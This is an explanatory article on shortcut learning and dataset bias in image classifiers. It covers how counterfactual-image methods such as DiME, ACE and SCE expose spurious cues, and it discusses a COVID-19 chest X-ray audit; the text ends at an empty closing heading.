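# Finding shortcut features and dataset biases in image classifiers with counterfactual images

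## Shortcuts, biased datasets and counterfactual images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Developers usually train it on a large set of labelled images, rather than writing its rules by hand, and adjust its internal weights to minimise the average error over all the images. This is called empirical risk minimisation. It does not constrain how the classifier arrives at a label, so the classifier can rely on any property of the pictures that tends to occur with that label.

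Image classifiers sometimes rely on the wrong property of an image. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture, and because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone. Another network recognised cows on grass but failed on cows on a beach. Researchers look for such failures by altering real images and recording how the classifier's output changes.

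### Cues in the data and shortcuts in the classifier

The task feature is the feature that defines the label, such as the shape of the animal or the lesion in the lung. A spurious cue is an image feature that goes with the label in a dataset but is not part of what the label means, such as the grass or the metal token. A shortcut is a spurious cue that a given classifier uses. If nearly every cow in a collection stands on grass, counting the pictures is enough to show that the collection is biased, but finding out whether a particular classifier depends on the grass requires examining the classifier.

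*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction formally. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut occurs when a model relies on such a correlation in its decisions. Relevance depends on what the user wants. The background is spurious if the user wants to sort birds by anatomy, but it is the task feature if they want to sort them by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. The definition does not depend on how strong the correlation is, so a feature that accompanies the label in every image can still be spurious.

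Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more pictures at random would weaken the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, which is one reason why making a dataset larger does not by itself remove its biases.

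Papers on shortcuts also use the terms spurious correlations, confounders, dataset bias and "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The paper proposes that a model has a shortcut if it wrongly relies on one feature over another, as shown by images in which the two features conflict.

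Geirhos and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why classifiers learn shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the objects, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images favours shape over these alternatives. The 2024 survey adds that training tends to settle on whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, and that very large networks can memorise the few images that contradict a shortcut, so training no longer pushes them to give it up.

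Classifiers can also use cues that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that JPEG compression and camera settings leave in pixels. They recompressed the training images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, and tied each class to one combination for a chosen share of its images. As that share rose, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images with the same class-by-class compression. Class and compression are also linked in the unaltered data, though more weakly. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in its larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but their training recipes also differed slightly, so the controlled experiment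 is better evidence. A person comparing two pictures by eye would probably miss a shortcut like this.

### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments in this field draw on a small stock of datasets.

| Dataset | Pictures | Label | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | computer-made images of a small square | square dark or bright | background dark or bright |
| CelebA, hair | celebrity faces | blond or not | man or woman |
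| CelebA, smile | the same faces with an added watermark | smiling or not | watermark faint or bold |
| Waterbirds | bird photographs on substituted backgrounds | waterbird or landbird | water or land |
| Camelyon17 | microscope images of tissue | breast cancer metastasis or healthy | colour cast of the hospital's slides |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | enlarged heart | pacemaker |
| NIH | chest X-rays | collapsed lung | chest drain |
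| ISIC | skin lesions | malignant or benign | ruler marks |

In several of these, the experimenters planted the cue and set its link to the label themselves, so they know the right finding in advance. Waterbirds is the clearest case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

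CelebA contains 202,599 face images, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Hair colour and gender are already correlated in the original data, with 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 images in the usual training set. Gender is a complicated cue that includes beard, hairstyle, make-up and chin shape. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add a simple cue, a watermark in the lower right corner of every face that is bolder or fainter depending on the label. They also choose Camelyon17 images from two hospitals, one with pinkish slides and the other with more purple ones, so that tint correlates with diagnosis. The same could happen in practice if one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other mainly treated cancer.

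The other three medical datasets have cues that arise from care itself. A patient with a collapsed lung often gets a chest drain, so the drain in the X-ray reveals an existing diagnosis. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, selected images from these datasets so that the cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases. This selection turns the natural cue into a planted one, but any other cues in the images remain unknown.

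### Why ordinary test scores hide a shortcut

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without, and a hospital's marker appears on 490 of the pneumonia images and 10 of the others. Images that share both a label and a cue value (here, whether the marker is present) form a group, so the archive has four groups. Suppose also that a classifier's output depends only on the marker.

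| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia, marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| pneumonia, no marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| healthy, marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| healthy, no marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The classifier is right on 980 of the 1,000 images, or 98%. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. A test set drawn at random from the archive would not expose the problem, because it would have about the same proportion of each group as the whole archive.

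Delzer and Bender trained classifiers on datasets with these proportions, using 800 images for training and 200 for validation. On Squares, the classifier scored 97.5% on the validation images, with an average group accuracy of 49.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. These figures are consistent with it misclassifying all four validation images in the two small groups and one image in the large groups. Its accuracy was 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size, although it had reached 100% in every group in training by memorising the eight exceptions in each small group. The hair-colour classifier did better, with an average group accuracy of 72.7% on test images, which fits the idea that classifiers are less likely to use a complicated cue as a shortcut. With only two validation images in each small group, the accuracy within such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so worst-group accuracy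 on the validation set is a crude guide for choosing between models.

Sagawa and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Their averages weight each group by its share of the data, so they are comparable to the 98% in the example above, not the 50%.

Someone who has recorded the cue for each image can also use the groups in training. Group reweighting is the family of fixes that use group labels to give rare groups more weight. Ordinary training and Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), one member of that family, differ in what they minimise over the weights θ, where ℓ is the error on one image x with label y, n the number of images and n_g the number in group g:

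$$\text{ordinary training: } \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad \text{Group DRO: } \min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Before this can be done, someone has to know what the shortcut cue is and label it.

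Even then, a gap between groups is indirect evidence. Weng and colleagues trained a classifier for enlarged hearts on X-rays in which every positive case had a pacemaker. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.98 on test images with the same bias and 0.58 on a balanced set. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers point out that the drop does not show which feature the classifier used. If pacemakers often appear with text markers on the film, either could be the shortcut. Separating the two would require pairs of images that differ only in the pacemaker.

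### Generators and counterfactual images

Archives rarely contain pairs of images that differ in only one thing, so researchers make the second image. A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real image that shows how it would look if one thing were different. The model that makes it is called the generator, and in this literature it is usually a GAN or a diffusion model.

A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of two networks that train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other tries to tell these pictures from real ones. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more convincing pictures. After training, small changes to the list change the picture smoothly, for example by making a face look older. To edit a real photograph, one first needs to find a list that reproduces it, and the reproduction may lose detail.

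A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the experimenters mix a clean image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step t grows, so that later steps are almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate ε from the noisy image, and with that estimate one can solve the equation for x₀. To invent a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To edit a real one, it starts from that picture with only part of the noise added. Weng and colleagues go to step 160 of 400 on their medical images, and then steer the denoising towards the change they want.

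A decision-flipping counterfactual is an image changed as little as possible, and realistically, until the classifier changes its answer. The edit must be realistic because faint, noise-like patterns that mean nothing to a human observer can also change the classifier's answer. Computing a realistic edit is a separate problem, usually solved by following the classifier's gradients through the generator. Delzer and Bender give an example from the watermarked faces. Starting from people who are not smiling, one edit towards "smiling" changes the mouth, while another leaves the mouth unchanged and makes the watermark bolder. The second edit suggests that the classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut.

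A cue-flipping counterfactual adds or removes a named cue and is meant to keep everything else the same. For example, if erasing a pacemaker while keeping the heart and lungs changes the classifier's output a lot, this suggests that the classifier uses the pacemaker.

### Three views of what the images can prove

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, aim to reveal the cue through edits guided by the classifier, so that nobody has to name it beforehand, which they consider unrealistic in complex fields. They also argue that the main alternative, heatmaps that colour each pixel by its contribution to the output, misses cues such as size, colour profile and the absence of an object. One of their datasets contains images of ovarian follicles, which are classed as primordial or growing by their cell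 layers. Of the 576 growing follicles, 459 are large, compared with 155 of the 931 primordial ones. A heatmap would presumably highlight the follicle whether the classifier used its layers or its size. An edit that only enlarges the follicle is much easier to interpret.

Weng and colleagues prefer to test a cue that somebody already suspects. Edits that flip a classifier's decision need expert inspection, and many different edits can flip the same decision. Researchers can instead flip a suspected cue across a whole test set and measure the average change in the classifier's output. This method cannot find cues that nobody suspected.

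Sceptics distrust both procedures because they rely on a generator, which may reproduce the bias in the pictures it learned from. Erasing a pacemaker might then also shrink the heart, and the change in the classifier's output would prove little about pacemakers. Weng and colleagues concede this risk. They reduce it by confining edits to a small region and by using only diseased patients to train the classifier that steers the edits. Delzer and Bender trained their diffusion model on the same skewed images as the classifier under study, so a bolder watermark in one of its edits could in principle reflect what the generator draws easily as much as what the classifier uses. Sceptics would give that watermark little weight until someone has checked the generator on a planted cue.

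## Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

Decision-flipping counterfactuals let an auditor look for a shortcut without first listing suspected cues. The auditor picks an image and a target label, an algorithm searches for an edit that makes the classifier give that label, and the auditor looks at what changed. Bender and colleagues note that judging the result takes knowledge of the subject but no expertise in data science.

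### The argument against heatmaps

Heatmaps, the main alternative, work well for some shortcuts. Delzer and Bender cite a well-known classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The tag is easy to spot on a heatmap because it has a fixed place, away from the horse.

A heatmap only shows where the important pixels are, and cues such as size or a colour cast have no specific location. A missing object is even harder to show. If a classifier answers "no collapsed lung" because the image has no chest drain, there are no drain pixels to highlight. An edit can add the drain, and the auditor can see the change.

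Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset, so that each cluster might correspond to one way the classifier reaches an answer. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to assign images to groups automatically and found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups.

Decision-flipping counterfactuals need expert inspection and can be hard to find. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the search is a difficult optimisation problem and can get stuck, which doesn't typically happen when computing a heatmap. Most of the differences between the algorithms below come from attempts to make this search reliable.

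### What the search minimises

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, write the task as a search under two conditions. Given a classifier f, an original image x and a target label y′, the counterfactual is the image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M},$$

where d measures how far the edited image is from the original and M is the set of realistic images. Nobody can write down M, so a generator stands in for it. In practice the algorithms also replace the condition f(x′) = y′ with a penalty, which gives an objective of roughly this form:

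$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{M}} \; \lambda_c\, L_{\text{class}}(f(x'), y') + \lambda_p\, L_{\text{perc}}(x', x) + \lambda_1 \lVert x' - x \rVert_1$$

The first term is the classifier loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label. It is 3.9 when that probability is 2%, 0.69 at 50%, and close to zero near 100%. The second term is a perceptual distance, which compares the two images by the features that another network extracts from them, so a slight shift of the whole picture adds little to it and a different face adds a lot. The third term is the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixels. The weights λ set the trade-off between the terms. If λ_c is too small, the search stays near the original and never changes the classifier's answer. If it is too large, the search makes changes that aren't needed to change the answer.

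### A worked example on Squares

The Squares dataset is simple enough to do this by hand. Let F be the brightness of the small square and B the brightness of the background, both between 0 and 1. The correct label is "bright" if F is above 0.5. Suppose a classifier has learned the score

$$s = F + 4B - 2.5$$

and answers "bright" when s is above zero. It gives four times as much weight to the background as to the square. Take an image with a dark square on a dark background, F = 0.2 and B = 0.2. The score is 0.2 + 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the classifier answers "dark", which is correct.

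If F and B are treated as two coordinates and change is measured as straight-line distance, the smallest change that brings the score to zero follows the score's gradient, (1, 4). A step of size t adds t to F and 4t to B, which raises the score by t + 16t = 17t. The score has to rise by 1.5, so t is about 0.088. The edited image has F ≈ 0.29 and B ≈ 0.55, so the background has crossed the midpoint while the square is still dark. A person would still label the image "dark", but the classifier's score is now at the threshold for "bright". The edit shows that the classifier relies on the background, and nobody had to suspect the background beforehand.

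A classifier with the weights swapped, s = 4F + B − 2.5, also scores the original image at −1.5. The same calculation then gives F ≈ 0.55 and B ≈ 0.29, so the edit mainly brightens the square. The edits therefore distinguish the two classifiers even though their scores on the original image are the same.

The edit also depends on the choice of distance. If the search minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead of the straight-line distance, it leaves the square unchanged and raises only the background, to 0.575. The total change is then 0.375, compared with 0.44 for the edit that changes both. This is why an absolute-value penalty tends to give sparser edits, which are easier to interpret.

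In a real image, the search has to change thousands of pixels, because F and B are not available as two numbers. It also has to keep the picture realistic, and the network's score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels.

### DiME

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which they believed was the first method to use a diffusion model to make counterfactual images. The diffusion model learns from unlabelled images. DiME works around the problem that ordinary classifiers learn only from clean images, so their gradients are a poor guide on the noisy images a diffusion model mostly processes.

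1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 of 200. The layout of the picture survives and some of the fine detail is lost.
2. From the current noisy image, run the diffusion model all the way to a clean image, without any guidance.
3. Compute the loss on that clean image (classifier loss plus perceptual distance) and its gradient.
4. Use the gradient to shift the next denoising step towards the target label, then go back to step 2 with the slightly less noisy image, until no noise remains.

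In symbols, with x̂₀ for the clean image from step 2, the fourth step is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_t) - \Sigma(x_t)\, g_t,\; \Sigma(x_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{\hat x_0} L(\hat x_0),$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next image. The exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. The factor 1/√ᾱ_t is a substitute that comes from the noising equation, in which the clean image enters x_t multiplied by √ᾱ_t. DiME also adds a small penalty on pixel changes. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed at the end, DiME starts over with a larger weight on the classifier loss (8, then 10, then 15), and counts the image as a failure if none of them works.

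Jeanneret and colleagues tested how much it matters that DiME applies the classifier to clean images instead of noisy ones. On a small random sample of CelebA faces, DiME flipped the classifier's answer for 97.9% of images, while a version that applied the classifier directly to the noisy images flipped 19.7%. Adding noise and removing it without guidance flipped 8.6%, so a few answers change merely because the image has gone through the generator.

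Step 2 requires a lot of computation. It takes 60 denoising steps the first time, 59 the next, and so on, for a total of 1,830. The paper reports about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model for one edit. Later methods reduce this. FastDiME, by Weng and colleagues, estimates the clean image in a single step. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), DVCE steers a single denoising run and stabilises the classifier's gradients by projecting them onto a cone. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the gradients to compute masks that confine the edit to the relevant parts of the picture.

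The same paper on DiME also raises a problem with asking for small edits. A common way to score edits of faces is to count how many of the 40 CelebA attributes change, with fewer being better. Suppose one method exposes every cue that the classifier uses and another only ever changes the main feature. The second gets the better score, although the first is the one that finds shortcuts. Jeanneret and colleagues propose a different measure, the correlation difference:

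$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \lvert c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa} \rvert$$

Here c_qa is the correlation between the target attribute q and another attribute a in the dataset's labels, and c^M_qa is the correlation between the changes method M makes to them. A lower score on the new measure is better. DiME changed 3.72 attributes per smile edit on average, against 4.63 for DiVE, an earlier method, but their scores on the new measure were almost the same, at 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE.

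The correlation difference is also flawed, because it treats the correlations in the data as the right answer. If a classifier ignores a correlated attribute, the edits should leave that attribute alone, but the measure would penalize the method for this. It therefore measures how well the edits reproduce the dataset's biases, not which of those biases the classifier uses.

### ACE

The next year, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took a different route with ACE. They started from adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that change an image by tiny amounts in whatever direction moves the classifier's answer fastest. On an ordinary classifier this produces only faint noise. ACE puts a diffusion model between the attack and the classifier. The attack changes the image x′, the diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it again, and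 only then does the classifier see the picture. With F_τ for this filter, ACE minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}(F_\tau(x');\, y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x).$$

The filter removes fine noise, so only changes that survive denoising, such as a different mouth, help the attack. On CelebA the filter uses 5 of 50 noise steps, few enough to keep the face recognisable, and the attack runs for 50 rounds.

The filter can also alter things that have nothing to do with the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues give the example of a smile edit that changes the person's hairstyle. ACE therefore has a second stage, which compares the edited image with the original and makes a mask of the regions that changed most. It then uses a technique called RePaint to run the last denoising steps again with the original image pasted back in outside the mask. The final image is identical to the original outside the mask, and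 the mask shows the auditor where to look.

ACE needs about 500 runs of the diffusion model per edit and is 3.6 times as fast as DiME. It made sparser, more local edits with an absolute-value distance and broader ones with a squared distance, as in the Squares example. It flipped the classifier's answer at least 95% of the time in tests on faces and driving scenes. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the rate ranged from 47% to 97%. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that on ImageNet the classifier also relies on the object's context, so choosing a target class without knowing anything about the image is unsound.

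### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) keeps ACE's filter and masking but changes the search. Bender and colleagues designed it after finding that earlier methods often failed on datasets with known shortcuts. They also argue that researchers had paid too much attention to how good the edited images looked. A rough edit that clearly shows what the classifier uses is more useful to an auditor than a beautiful one that doesn't.

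1. Train a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier with a smoother score.
2. Add a little noise to the image, denoise it with the diffusion model, and compute the gradient of the surrogate's score back through the denoising.
3. Move the image a small step along that gradient, remove any part of the step that repeats an earlier edit of the same image, and reset regions that have hardly changed to their original pixels.
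4. Show the result to the original classifier. Stop if its score has passed a set threshold, and otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Return to the original image and search for another edit.

Finally, SCE groups the edits from the whole dataset by the kind of change they make and ranks the groups from strongest to weakest change. Each part of SCE addresses a failure that Bender and colleagues saw in ACE, DiME and FastDiME.

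#### Searches that never flip the answer

In the worked example above, the score rises at a steady rate, so following the gradient always leads to the boundary. But a trained network's score can be almost flat over a wide range and then change abruptly, and it has small bumps where the search gets stuck. On Squares, ACE flipped the classifier's answer for 3.4% of images and DiME for 31.9%.

SCE addresses this with a surrogate trained to match the classifier's outputs on images that have been altered in various ways, including blends of two pictures and adversarial changes. Training also uses softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence, and the surrogate's activation functions have no flat stretches. Its score therefore follows the broad trend of the original with fewer bumps. The surrogate can slow the search down or send it the wrong way, but it can't cause a false report of a flip,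 because the original classifier still determines when the search stops.

On Squares, SCE changed the classifier's answer for every image with the surrogate, but for only 2% without it. On Camelyon17, SCE changed the answer for only 53% of images, compared with 93% for DiME, so an auditor using SCE would get no edit that changes the answer for almost half of the images.

#### Adversarial noise

A changed answer is useless if noise caused it. The generator removes most ordinary noise, but a seemingly minor change to a realistic image can still happen to flip the classifier's answer. Such an edit is worse than none because it may lead the auditor to believe that an irrelevant detail matters.

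To measure this, Bender and colleagues trained a new imitation of the classifier from a different random start and counted how many of the edits also changed its answer. Edits that exploit a quirk of one set of weights should fail this test. On faces with an added watermark, 12.4% of DiME's edits passed, 55.9% of ACE's and all of SCE's. When the researchers removed the diffusion model from SCE, its rate on Squares fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, so the diffusion model still contributes even with the surrogate.

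The comparison may somewhat favour SCE. SCE's search follows one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another, so edits that work on imitations in general would pass more easily. However, ACE did better than SCE on the ordinary smile task, at 98.0% against 92.6%, which suggests that the test does not simply favour SCE.

#### One edit where several cues matter

A classifier may use several cues at once, and a search that stops as soon as the answer flips shows only one of them. Rerunning DiME or ACE with different random noise often produces the same edit. SCE avoids this by blocking changes it has already made. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first edit removes the bow tie, the second must keep it and removes the hat instead. Zeid and Bender's version adds up the pixel differences of all earlier edits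 and excludes the changed regions from the next search.

On Squares, two edits of the same image differed by 0.96 with the lock and by 0.07 with random restarts instead, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of the changes. However, SCE found only one or two distinct edits per image in the experiments.

#### A bias towards features that cover few pixels

The last failure comes from the distance penalty. The worked example treated F and B as one number each, but a pixel penalty sums the change over every pixel. Suppose the image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, of which the square covers 8 × 8 = 64 and the background covers the other 4,032. Raising the background by 0.01 increases the score by 0.04 and adds 40.3 to the penalty. Raising the square by 0.04 increases the score by the same amount but adds only 2.6. Changing the background therefore incurs a penalty almost 16 times as large, even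 though the classifier relies mainly on the background.

| Edit that brings the score to zero | Square F | Background B | Total pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in F and B | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1,429 |
| Background only | 0.20 | 0.575 | 1,512 |
| Smallest change in pixels | 1.00 | 0.375 | 757 |

The edit with the smallest total pixel change raises the square to its maximum of 1.0, which brings the score to −0.7, and then changes the background just enough to flip the classifier's answer. The auditor sees a dark square turn bright on a background that is still dark, and wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the task feature. Nothing in the picture reveals the mistake. Minimizing the sum of squared pixel changes gives the same edit.

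SCE has no separate component for this problem and even keeps a penalty on pixel changes. Bender and colleagues rely on the surrogate, whose gradients follow the classifier's broad trends and should therefore point to the features the classifier depends on most. The lock can also help. If it holds the square at 0.2 in the second search, only the background can change, and it has to rise to 0.575, so the shortcut shows up in the second edit. Their experiments also suggest that pixel counts may not fully explain the problem. When they removed both the pixel penalty and the masking from SCE, its edits on Squares changed the background about a quarter as often as before, so although a pixel penalty can hide a large cue, removing the penalty isn't enough to reveal it.

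### Reading the edits

A single edit is weak evidence, because the search may have failed in any of these ways or found a change that matters only for that picture. Auditors therefore look for changes that recur across many edits. Jeanneret and colleagues did this with ACE on a face classifier. Many of the edits that changed the classifier's answer from "young" to "old" added a frown, and many that changed it from "not smiling" to "smiling" added high cheekbones and red cheeks.

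They then tested both ideas on real photographs. They photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. The classifier also answered "smiling" for a person with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. Each test used very few photographs, so the results show that these features can change the answer but give little evidence of how often they do. The tests are still useful because they didn't involve a generator.

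Grouping the edits, as SCE does, makes recurring changes easier to notice. On the hair-colour task, SCE darkened the hair in some pictures and altered features associated with being a man or a woman in others. On the smile task, it sometimes covered the mouth with heavy make-up and sometimes outlined the face in black without changing the smile. This last edit is harder to describe, and people may disagree about what it shows. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* argues that an auditor should ideally be able to inspect which concepts led to an edit instead of guessing them from the pixels.

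It helps to write a guess about what the classifier uses in a form that could turn out to be false. Suppose an auditor edits 200 unsmiling faces from the watermarked collection, and the watermark becomes bolder in most of them. "The classifier uses the watermark" is too vague to test, so the auditor could instead predict that making the watermark bolder, with the mouth unchanged, raises the probability of "smiling" on faces outside the 200. This prediction specifies the cue, the direction of the effect and the images to check it on. It could fail if, for example, the original edits had also changed the mouth slightly and that was what changed the classifier's answer.

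## Cues found in chest X-ray, skin and eye classifiers

Most of the evidence that altered images can reveal shortcuts nobody planted comes from medicine. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported on the pneumonia network that relied on hospital markers. Su-In Lee's group at the University of Washington later audited classifiers for COVID-19 and skin cancer, and a team at Google audited classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays. The researchers used different image generators and differed in how thoroughly they checked what the generated images suggested.

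### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 many research groups trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported very high scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the scores came from how the groups had assembled their data. The positive and negative films came from separate sources, so any difference between the sources, even in the style of the lettering on the film, was correlated with the label.

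In the earlier example of the hospital archive, 20 of the 1,000 films contradicted the marker, but here almost none do. If none do, group reweighting can't help, because the groups it would give more weight to are empty. Janizek similarly notes in an article by the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, that techniques for countering such associations work when the association is weaker but not when it is perfect.

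The researchers built one dataset that imitates the published ones and another, from a single Spanish region, that they expected to contain fewer spurious cues.

| Dataset | Films | Source | Number of films | Share taken front to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | negative | one hospital in the United States | 112,120 | 40% |
| Mixed | positive | figures in publications and websites | 408 | 26% |
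| Spanish | negative | one hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 4.7% |
| Spanish | positive | several hospitals in the same region | 1,596 | 58.1% |

The last column refers to the direction of the beam. In a standard film, the X-rays enter through the patient's back. When a patient is too ill for this view, staff often take the film at the bedside, with the X-rays entering through the front. In the Spanish dataset, beam direction alone is therefore a good predictor of the label, even though all the films come from one region.

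DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset. Each model had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from its own dataset, but the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. They call this a loss of half the predictive performance, which is reasonable if performance is measured from the chance level of 0.5. Training on the Spanish data did not solve the problem.

The researchers checked several other possible causes of the drop at new hospitals. Two simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not cause the drop. The meaning of "positive" also differs between the two datasets, because films that appear in publications probably show more visible disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels come from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

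#### Heatmaps and altered films

To find out which cues the models used, the researchers first made heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. For pixel i of a film x, it computes

$$\varphi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where f is the classifier's output, x′ is a negative training film drawn at random and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the same pixel in negative films and if the output is sensitive to it while x′ gradually blends into x.

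The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows that appear only in the films copied from publications, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

For the altered films, the researchers used a CycleGAN, which consists of two generators that train together. G turns negative films into positive-looking ones and F does the reverse. Besides the usual GAN training, both have to satisfy a further condition,

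$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(X)) - X \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(Y)) - Y \rVert_1,$$

where X is a negative film and Y a positive one. The penalty is small if a film that passes through both generators comes back almost unchanged, which stops the generators from simply drawing a different patient.

The generators increased or decreased the opacity of both lungs, which fits how the disease appears on X-rays. They also added or removed side markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. The border changes probably reflect differences in how patients stood and the direction of the beam.

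A CycleGAN is trained without the classifier, so these images differ from the decision-flipping counterfactuals described so far. The images show how the two sources differ, which is evidence that the data contain cues but not that a classifier uses them as shortcuts. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the altered films to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They concluded that the GAN had altered most of the features that the classifiers used, but the result would look the same if it had altered only a few influential ones.

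#### Tests on real films

The best evidence from this audit comes from the researchers' manual edits. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative film. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive films. The model outputs log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
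|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative film's marker on a positive film | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| positive film's marker on a negative film | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| shoulders moved up in a negative film | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Pasting anything into a film creates edges that could affect the model, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive film's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's output more than the marker did. The shoulder edit gave a similar result.

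These tests don't depend on a generator, and they show that the markers and the position of the shoulders can change the predicted probability. The figures come from individual films, so they don't show the average size of the effect. None of the three edits would have changed the classification at a 50% threshold, which suggests that the model combines several cues.

Some shortcuts may still work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and these had AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If men were more likely to test positive at both places, a COVID-19 classifier could do fairly well at a new hospital by recognising men. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. They did not measure this share directly, but inferred it from the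 half of the performance that was lost at new hospitals and from cues that could explain part of the rest.

#### What followed

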